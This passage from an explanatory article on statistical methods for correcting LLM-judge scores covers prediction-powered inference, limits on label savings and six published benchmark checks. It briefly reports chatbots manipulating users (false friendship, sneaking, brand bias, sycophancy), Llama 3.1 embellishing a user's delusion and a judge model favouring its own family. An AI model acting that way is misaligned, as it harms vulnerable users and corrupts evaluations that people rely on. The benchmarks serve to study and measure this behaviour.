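A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. Software chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise, so a useless judge gets a weight near 0 and does little harm. The table compares the methods for Alder, with 10,000 answers scored by the judge and 200 random answers labelled by people.

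| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±8.7 |
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight 1 | ±5.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight (0.63) | ±5.4 |

(The first margin was ±8.5 earlier because that sample had equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. A random sample has about 120 and 80.)

With the best weight on the judge's scores, 200 human labels give about the same precision as 320 human labels without a judge. Estimating the difference between Alder and Birch to within ±5 points would take about 475 human labels per model with the judge, or 750 without it.

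This precision depends on the labelled answers being a random sample of the answers the team wants to score. Suppose the team uses the 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers from the first example, although 60% of Alder's answers are correct. The judge passes 60% of this sample and people pass 50%, so the original method subtracts 10 points instead of 6 and arrives at 56%. PPI++ arrives at about 54%. The correction by sensitivity and specificity still gives 60%, because those two rates don't depend on the share of correct answers in the sample. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations and prefer the older correction for that reason.

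Prediction-powered inference is more precise than the older correction when people can label random answers from every candidate. It did best overall in Fiedler's comparison, though in biology it overstated Gemma's lead by more than 9 points. The published intervals imply that Gemma led by about 13 points on the labelled questions, so an unlucky split of the questions probably caused most of that error. The older correction can use labels from another model or another mix of answers, but only if the judge's error rates are the same on the answers being scored.

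### The limit on savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how many human labels any such method could save. They considered pass/fail verdicts, with a random sample of answers that both people and the judge have marked and a larger random sample that only the judge has marked. They then proved that no unbiased estimate can be more precise than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. Its gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the human and judge verdicts. With unlimited judged answers, each label is worth

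$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a judge. For Alder, $\rho^2$ is 0.385, so the most that any number of judged answers could achieve is a factor of 1.63.

Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no better than the model it marks. It assumes the judge agrees with people on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the model is right. Under these conditions $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

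For example, a new model might get 90 of 100 answers right, with a judge that agrees with people on 90. The most useful judge of this kind flags all ten bad answers and ten good ones by mistake. The answers it passes are all good, so labelling them adds no information, but each flagged answer is equally likely to be good or bad. The remaining variance is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.09 without the judge, so each human label is as informative as 1.8 would be otherwise. As bad answers become rarer, this figure approaches 2 but never reaches it.

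A judge that passes every answer would also agree with people on 90 of the 100 answers, but it would not reduce the number of human labels needed. Dorner and colleagues show that no level of agreement below 100% guarantees a reduction.

The judge saves even fewer human labels if the new model correctly answers every question that the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. If the questions have two options and the judge's own answers serve as the key, the judge can reduce the number of labels by at most a ninth. Without correction, it would rank several of these better models in reverse order, because it marks a model wrong on every question that the model gets right and the judge gets wrong.

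Dorner and colleagues also calculated the possible savings from real results on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench. With pass/fail verdicts, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below 2 on MMLU. They also split MMLU into its 57 subjects, in case the judge was better than the model in some of them. When GPT-4 judged stronger models, the factor was below 2 in every subject.

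Newer judges can fall outside the theorem's assumptions, because checking an answer is often easier than writing one. A judge that cannot write a good research report may still be able to tell whether one cites its sources. In a more general version of the theorem, the judge makes a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many mistakes as the model, and the limit becomes $2/\varepsilon$. If a model fails 20% of the items and the judge is wrong on 5%, the limit is 8. The real saving would be smaller, since even if all of the judge's mistakes were false alarms, which is the best case, each label would be worth only 4 labels used without the judge. The limit of 2 is most relevant to subjects such as hard maths without worked solutions, where the judge has to solve the problem to mark the answer.

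Choosing a weight for each comparison can help estimate the gap between two models more precisely. But a model may then have a different estimated score in each comparison, and the comparisons may not fit into a single ranking.

### Several judges and longer scales

The corrections above treat one judge at a time, and the ones based on sensitivity and specificity need pass/fail verdicts. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, present a more flexible method from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They fit a regression to all the marks from people and judges together. For marks from 1 to 10, the core of the model is

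$$\phi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{grader, model}}$$

$\phi$ is a position on a continuous scale. The software estimates the cut-off points that divide this scale into ten marks. The grader term measures how lenient a person or judge is in general. The model term measures how good a candidate is, and the last term measures whether a particular grader favours a particular candidate.

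In the earlier example, a judge gave every letter an extra point and Birch's letters a further half point for their bullet points. The grader term would capture the extra point, and the last term would capture the half point that reversed the order. The regression gives a range of plausible values for each.

The method can also show whether graders disagree because of noise or because of consistent habits. In one example, most of the disagreement between human and machine graders came from people giving higher marks on every kind of question. Krippendorff's alpha between the two groups was below zero, which could look like noise, but it rose substantially when the researchers subtracted each grader's general leniency. All of the examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but provide no evidence about real judges.

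The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a summary for a wider audience, emphasises that researchers can evaluate the models and the judges at the same time. This works only if the regression contains the right terms. In one example, the paper compares two models without a term for favouritism and concludes that a researcher can confidently choose the one with the higher estimate. If the judge favoured that model, the regression would count part of the favouritism as quality. Adding the missing term requires human marks for both models, so people still need to label answers from each candidate.

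The paper also mentions a common rule that treats differences between graders below 0.18 on the log-odds scale as practically zero. On a pass/fail benchmark, a bias of 0.18 would raise a pass rate of 50% to 54.5%. This 4.5-point increase is larger than the gap between many models ranked next to each other, so a team comparing models with similar scores needs a stricter limit.

### Bounds on the judge's errors

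With very few labels, the estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be far from the truth, but a team may still be confident that the true values lie within certain limits. If a judge with sensitivity between 85% and 95% and specificity between 60% and 80% passes 66% of the answers, the true pass rate must be between 47% and 71%. Such a range is too wide to rank models, but it can stabilise an estimate from a small sample.

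*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into a statistical model. Its three unknowns are the candidate's failure rate, the share of failures that the judge catches and the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The software finds the values that make all the human and judge labels most probable, while keeping the judge's error rates within set bounds. These bounds can come from outside knowledge, but in the paper's experiments they are 75% intervals calculated from the human labels. More labels make the intervals narrower. For example, if people found 20 failures and the judge caught 16 of them, the bounds on its catch rate would be about 67% and 87%.

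The researchers estimated how often a small model misclassified toxic comments and how often Alpaca-7B, an older chatbot, gave unsafe replies. Compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods, the bounds reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, which is equivalent to having about 10% more labels. A second version grouped the answers by the judge's confidence and estimated separate error rates for each group. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, equivalent to having about 40% more labels. Both gains were largest when labels were scarce.

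The limit that Dorner and colleagues proved covers only unbiased estimates, so it does not apply to this method, which accepts some bias in return for less noise. If the bounds are fixed and wrong, the bias remains however many answers the judge marks. When failures are rare, the estimate is most sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. At a failure rate of 5%, a small mistake in that rate distorts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal mistake in the catch rate. The theory covers only error rates fixed at single values, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for using the same labels for both the bounds and the estimate.

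Each experiment estimated one model's failure rate, so the paper does not test whether bounds improve a ranking. A team that applied bounds from older models to a new one would face the same problem as with the shared correction.

### Which answers to label

Random samples from a good model contain few failures, so people may instead label equal numbers of answers that the judge passed and failed. Calculating the judge's sensitivity and specificity directly from such a sample gives a badly wrong correction. Suppose people label 100 of Alder's answers that the judge passed and 100 that it failed. About 82 of the passes and 18 of the fails will be correct. Sensitivity and specificity will then both appear to be 82%, instead of the real 90% and 70%, and the corrected score will be 75% instead of 60%.

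Weighting each group by its share of all the answers corrects this. The judge passed 66% and failed 34%, so the estimate is 0.66 × 0.82 + 0.34 × 0.18, or 60%. The margin is about ±5.6 points, nearly as small as with prediction-powered inference using the best weight. The same weighting works for groups based on the judge's confidence, so a team can label more answers where confidence is low. But the team still has to label some answers from every group, including those where confidence is high.

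When a team can choose how many correct and incorrect answers to include, for example from an existing labelled collection, Lee and colleagues recommend starting with about ten of each. They then divide the remaining labels roughly in the ratio

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{1-s}}$$

For Alder this is close to an even split. For a model with a true pass rate of 90% and a judge with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, it assigns 156 of 200 labels to correct answers and 44 to incorrect ones, which reduces the margin from ±5.2 points with an even split to ±4.4. This works well for estimating one model's score, but it leaves few incorrect answers for checking whether the judge is more lenient with some models than with others.

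To compare two models, people should label both models' answers to the same items. Difficult items lower both scores, so much of the variation due to difficulty cancels in the difference. If exactly one of Alder and Birch is right on 25% of the items, measuring the gap to within 5 points from labels alone would take about 380 shared items, or 750 per model if each model answered different items.

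A spot check that pools all the candidates can hide a bias towards one of them. Suppose people label 40 wrong answers from each of ten models. The judge correctly rejects 28 of the 40 for nine of the models but only 20 for the newest, whose mistakes are harder to spot. The pooled specificity is 68%, close to the other nine models' 70%. If the new model's true pass rate is 55% and the judge's sensitivity is 90%, its raw score will be 72%. Correcting this with the pooled rate gives 69%. An older model with a true pass rate of 60% gets 59% after the same correction, so the new model ranks ten points above a better one. Checking each model's counts separately would have revealed the problem, since 20 out of 40 is well below 70%.

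Human labels remain useful when the judge changes, because the team can run the new judge on the same answers and measure its error rates again. They are much less useful when the model being tested changes. A new model may make subtler mistakes or write in a style that the judge prefers, and labels on older models' answers contain no information about either. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring error rates for each model before sharing a correction between models, although this requires some of the labelling that sharing was meant to avoid. Without labels for a new model, a team can still publish the raw score, but it has no sound basis for a corrected score or a narrow margin of error.

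## What published benchmarks report about their own judges

The six cases in this section date from 2025 and 2026. Each reports enough about its human check for readers to work out which model comparisons its scores can support.

### Manipulative replies

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots manipulate their users. They sent 660 prompts to 14 models, and three judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) marked the replies for six "dark patterns". These include user retention (false friendship that keeps people chatting), sneaking (changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it) and brand bias (favouring the developer's own products). The headline rates appear to pool the three judges' verdicts.

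Three people labelled 1,680 of the replies, or 20 per model in each category. The table shows each judge's kappa with their labels.

| Category | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 95% to 99% |
| Posing as human | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 83% to 91% |
| User retention | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 81% to 88% |
| Sycophancy | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 89% to 95% |
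| Sneaking | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 72% to 78% |
| Brand bias | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 79% to 88% |
| All categories | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 86% to 89% |

The average kappa across the six categories is between 0.58 and 0.66, depending on the judge. The overall kappas are higher and look acceptable, but pooling the categories inflates them because some patterns are common and others rare. A judge that always answered "yes" for user retention and "no" for sycophancy would have a kappa of 0 in each category but a positive kappa when the two were pooled.

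A judge can agree with people on most replies and still miss most of the sycophancy they find. The published figures imply that people found sycophancy in only about 8% of the replies they checked for it. Gemini caught 35% of those cases and Claude 43%, yet both agreed with people at least 89% of the time because most replies contained no sycophancy. GPT-4o caught 87% of the cases, but it flagged brand bias too often, in about 32% of replies compared with about 14% for people.

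People also find sycophancy hard to label. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), a study of AI writing partners, three annotators had a kappa of 0.63 on whether a model policed the user's tone but only 0.11 on sycophancy. The sycophancy figure is low partly because they marked it as present in nearly every case, which raises the agreement expected by chance. The agreement table in *DarkBench* does not report agreement between people, so it does not show whether disagreement comes from the judges or the definitions.

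The scores support a broad comparison. The four Claude models showed dark patterns in 30% to 36% of replies and the other ten in 48% to 61%, a gap far larger than sampling error. One judge's figures in the appendix are much lower than the headline figures (for GPT-4, 30% rather than 49%), but they rank the 11 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the same order, apart from ties.

Smaller differences in score are less reliable. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are one point apart, but two models tested on 660 prompts need to differ by about five points to rule out chance, even with a perfect judge. Rankings within a category are less reliable still. Gemini rated its own family more leniently on brand bias than the other two judges did, and 20 labelled replies per model are too few to measure this favouritism.

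*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports even less agreement. It used a judge to detect eight manipulative cues in conversations, and the judge's labels matched human labels 57% of the time on a sample that included deliberately difficult cases. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 between experts and the judge and −0.05 between experts and laypeople. The researchers took this as a sign that the judge captured a more stable idea of manipulation than laypeople did. But an alpha of 0.15 is close to chance, so the comparison mostly shows that the experts and laypeople did not share a definition.

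### Replies to people with psychosis

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested judges on replies to people with delusions or hallucinations. They turned published psychiatric case descriptions into 16 messages, including one from a user who believes that hostile forces want to steal his magical powers. Four models replied to each message, and the judges checked the 64 replies against seven yes-or-no criteria that the researchers had developed with psychologists and psychiatrists.

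Two people without clinical training labelled all 448 combinations of answer and criterion. The kappa between them was 0.80, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. Against the labels they agreed on, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75, Qwen 32B 0.68 and Kimi K2 0.56. A majority vote of the three models had a kappa of 0.74, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

Gemini's 0.75 can't be compared directly with the human 0.80, because the first measures a judge's agreement with a consensus and the second measures agreement between two individuals, whose mistakes both lower it. If two people make mistakes independently and equally often, each one's kappa with the right answers is roughly the square root of their kappa with each other. For these two, that is about 0.89, so Gemini was less reliable than either of them.

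Agreement also differed widely between criteria, which the average does not show. On whether an answer fails to suggest professional help, the majority vote had a kappa of 0.97 and Gemini had 1.00. On whether it encourages or embellishes the delusion, the majority vote had a kappa of only 0.34. Reese and colleagues suggest that embellishment is harder to define by what a reply contains than a referral, which is either present or absent.

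The weakest criterion, whether an answer embellishes a delusion, is also one of the most important for safety. Llama 3.1 told the user with magical powers to protect himself with a barrier, "physical or metaphysical", depending on the nature of his powers. A benchmark that averaged the seven criteria could miss a model's tendency to embellish delusions. Suppose a quarter of all answers do so, and a judge catches half of them and clears 84% of the rest, which gives it a kappa of 0.34. If Alder embellishes in 10% of its answers and Birch in 40%, the judge reports a gap of about 10 points instead of 30. That gap adds only about 1.5 points to the difference between the models' seven-criterion averages.

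With only 64 answers, the figure of 0.34 is uncertain by at least ±0.23. Each model has just 16 answers, so if a model fails a criterion half the time, its measured failure rate has a margin of error of about ±24 points. The results are useful for deciding which criteria a judge can handle, but they are too imprecise to rank the four models.

Newer benchmarks in this area have weaker checks. *DelusionEval* (2026) measures whether chatbots encourage delusions, and takes its judge prompts, cut-off scores and human check from an earlier study. That check found a kappa of 0.57 and an accuracy of 78%. The earlier researchers chose the cut-offs to avoid false alarms, which tends to let more bad replies through. Using the same figures for newer chatbots assumes that the judge's error rates have not changed.

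Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, collected new labels for 1,680 dialogues from six of their 13 models, with two annotators for each dialogue. They chose the scenarios by ranking the judge's scores, in order to cover different degrees of manipulation. If high-scoring dialogues are overrepresented, the annotators saw too few of the dialogues in which the judge missed manipulation.

### Exam answers and scientific laws

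Judges often do better when they have a reference solution and precise criteria. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, introduced SciLaws-Bench, a set of 118 problems in which a model has to find a formula that explains scientific data. Software measures how well the formula fits. GPT-5.4 mini, which can run code to test the formula, then gives two further scores:

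- validity, the share of a list of scientific requirements that the formula meets;
- structure, a mark on five levels from 0 to 1 for how much of a hidden equation the model has recovered from simulated experiments.

GPT-4.1 judges a third question, whether a model can write down the published formula from memory.

Five researchers with scientific training checked 135 items for each score, 15 from each of nine models, without seeing the judge's mark or the model's name. The sample was spread across the judge's high and low marks so that one common verdict would not dominate. It did not include the other five models.

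| Score | Judge's kappa with the experts' majority | Average kappa between two experts (range) | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.82 | 0.87 (0.82 to 0.91) | 92% |
| Structure | 0.84 | 0.84 (0.74 to 0.90) | 67% |
| Memory | 0.77 | 0.76 (0.62 to 0.88) | 89% |

(The kappas for structure are weighted.)

Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges are about as reliable as the experts, because every judge's kappa falls within the range for pairs of experts. But this again compares a judge's agreement with a majority to the agreement between two individual experts. By the square-root rule, a typical expert's kappa with the right answers would be about 0.93 for validity, 0.92 for structure and 0.87 for memory. The judges are good, but probably slightly less reliable than one of these experts.

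The judge's scores are good enough to support the benchmark's clearest result, that GPT-6 beat GPT-5.5 on structure by 14.2 points out of 100, with a 95% interval of 8.9 to 19.7. That interval accounts for the choice of problems but not for the judge's errors. In the human check, the judge was exactly right on two thirds of the answers and one level off on nearly all the others, an average error of 8.7 points. Even if every error on GPT-6's answers favoured GPT-6 and the errors on GPT-5.5's answers cancelled out, errors of this size would not explain the whole gap.

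GPT-6 led by only 1.1 points on validity, with an interval from −2.9 to 4.9, so the order of the two models is unknown. It is also unknown which model came second on structure, where Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 were 0.4 points apart.

GPT-5.4 mini was also one of the 14 candidates. It came thirteenth on fit, which involves no judge, and thirteenth on both scores it awarded, so it cannot have favoured itself by much. It might still favour other OpenAI models, and 15 answers per model are too few to rule out a small preference.

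*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 880 written questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Sabiá-4, a Brazilian model, wrote the marking criteria from the official answers and judged every answer, and it was also one of the models tested. Two people labelled only 200 criteria, taken from five models' answers to 11 of the questions. Their kappas with the judge were 0.69 and 0.64, and their kappa with each other was 0.82. All three kappas compare one individual rater with another, so they can be compared fairly, and they show that the judge is less reliable than a person.

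Santos and colleagues report that most of the judge's errors were lenient, which they consider preferable to strictness in a benchmark that ranks models. But leniency preserves a ranking only if it is similar for every model, and 40 criteria per model is a small sample for checking this.

The agreement figures also suggest that the sample was unusual. The three kappas and the matching rates of raw agreement (94.5% between the people, 89.5% and 87% with the judge) allow only two possibilities. Either the people passed about 81% of the criteria and the judge 74%, or the people passed about 19% and the judge 26%. Only in the second case is the judge more lenient than the people. But models receive about 80% of the available marks on the whole benchmark, so the sample must have consisted mainly of poor answers, with only about 40 criteria that the people considered met.

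For the best models, the judge's accuracy on met criteria matters most. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 9.10 out of 10 and GPT-5.4 second with 8.92. Both meet about nine tenths of the criteria, so this gap could arise if the judge recognised met criteria two percentage points more often in Gemini's answers than in GPT-5.4's. A sample with 40 met criteria is too small to detect that difference. Failed requests count as zero, which lowered Gemini's score by about 0.06 points, three times the gap between the second and third models.

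The top five models scored within 0.27 points of each other, and their order is uncertain. The check is good enough to show that they scored higher than the two small Llama models at the bottom, which scored 4.35 and 4.18.

### Average error instead of agreement

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared judges' marks with experts' existing marks on four sets of material: 235 school essays, 596 replies to harmful requests, 48 answers about biology and 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA. They measured error as the average distance between the judge's mark and the expert's, as a share of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 6, an error of 10% is half a mark.

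The researchers used five models as judges, one at a time, and compared a plain rubric with more elaborate methods. In one method, a language model rewrote the rubric in more detail. In another, software optimised the prompt on artificial examples. The table gives the errors of GPT-4.1 and of the weaker judges used as a baseline.

| Material | Plain rubric | Rewritten rubric | Optimised prompt | Baseline judge |
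|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 13.4% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 28.6% |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8% | 43.6% | 46.9% | 34.6% |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% | – |
| DNA orders | 3.8% | 13.3% | 18.8% | 12.9% |

The report's headline figure of 9 to 25 percentage points is the reduction in error relative to the baseline judges, not the error itself. Even a large reduction is a modest achievement here, because the baselines were Prometheus, a family of older open models trained for grading, and GPT-4.1 nano, a small model.

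When Dev and colleagues compared methods, the elaborate prompts rarely helped GPT-4.1 and sometimes made it a far worse judge. They suspect that the optimised prompts fitted the artificial examples too closely. Splitting a long list of criteria into separate questions did help a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error on the biology answers fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. They still advise starting with the plain rubric.

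An average error can also make a useless judge look acceptable, because it is not corrected for chance. With the optimised prompt, four of the five judges had the same error of 18.8% on the DNA orders. The most likely explanation is that they gave every attempt the same mark. Such a judge cannot rank anything, even though its marks differ from the experts' by less than a fifth of the scale on average.

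Dev and colleagues also ran a small pilot with non-experts. Three administrative assistants marked 47 essays, and three research assistants marked the 48 biology answers. In an unadjusted comparison, GPT-4.1's error was 3.7 points lower than theirs on the essays and 5.3 points lower on biology, at less than a thousandth of the cost. In the regression the researchers prefer, which has a separate term for each grader, the advantage was 3.0 points on the essays and 1.5 on biology, and the biology result was not statistically significant.

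That regression is hard to interpret because a separate term for each grader already accounts for any difference between the human graders and the autograder. The plain figures are clearer, but with three people per task they show only that GPT-4.1 did better than these particular people.

The report does not support any ranking of candidate models, because pupils wrote the essays and one model wrote all the biology answers. A single average error also does not show whether a judge scores some models more generously than others.

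### Checking the ranking itself

The checks so far test individual marks, but Arena compares overall ratings for AutoEval. This service, from July 2026, gives new models a provisional place on Arena's leaderboards. Its judge is a reward model that Arena trained on millions of its visitors' votes.

To rate a new model, Arena takes real prompts from its website and other models' answers to them, then has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers, and the software converts the difference into a probability that a visitor would prefer the new model's answer. Arena combines these artificial votes with the human votes on other models and calculates a rating in the usual way. The whole process takes less than an hour. The leaderboard labels the rating "AutoEval" until enough people have voted on the new model.

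As a test, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate models that came out later. The resulting ranking correlated with the human-vote ranking at more than 0.98, and most of the ratings were within the human confidence intervals. In a test on pairs from more than 40 models, AutoEval chose the right model over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 points, and every time when it was more than 15.

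These gaps are small. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 10-point lead wins 51.4% of comparisons, and one with a 15-point lead wins 52.2%. AutoEval therefore seems able to separate much more closely matched models than the general-purpose judges in earlier sections. Its training on the same kind of votes probably explains much of this advantage. Arena reports that its reward model predicts votes 8% to 10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

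In a ranking of 40 models, a correlation of 0.98 is compatible with a typical error of about two places, so a model that AutoEval ranks first could really be third. Even the human votes cannot distinguish two models that are less than 5 points apart.

The test also covers only models released in the months after the training data ends. Arena notes that visitors' expectations change and that the differences between good models become subtler, so the reward model needs regular retraining. A model with an unfamiliar style could get a misleading rating even if the correlation across all models stays high. As a safeguard, Arena eventually replaces every provisional rating with one based on human votes.

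If visitors favor attractive formatting or miss factual errors, a reward model trained on their votes will probably do the same, and the correlation will be just as high.

### The six cases compared

| Case | Judges | Human check | Judge against people | People against people | Comparisons it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkBench | Three, apparently pooled | 1,680 replies from 14 models | Kappa 0.70 to 0.75 overall, 0.27 to 0.98 by category | – | Claude models against the rest |
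| Psychosis replies | Three, singly and by majority vote | 64 answers from four models, seven criteria each | Kappa 0.56 to 0.75 overall, 0.34 to 1.00 by criterion | Kappa 0.80 | None between models |
| SciLaws-Bench | One for each score | 135 items per score, from nine of 14 models | Kappa 0.77 to 0.84 | Kappa 0.76 to 0.87 on average | GPT-6 against GPT-5.5 on structure, but not on validity |
| BLUEX v2 | One, also a candidate | 200 criteria, from five of 21 models | Kappa 0.64 and 0.69 | Kappa 0.82 | Leading models against the weakest, but not the order of the top five |
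| RAND autograders | Five, one at a time | Expert marks on 48 to 596 items per set | Error of 4% to 13% for GPT-4.1 with a plain rubric | – | Grading methods, not candidate models |
| Arena AutoEval | One reward model | Later votes on more than 40 models | Rank correlation above 0.98 | Votes cannot separate models within 5 points | Visitors' preferences between models more than about 10 points apart |
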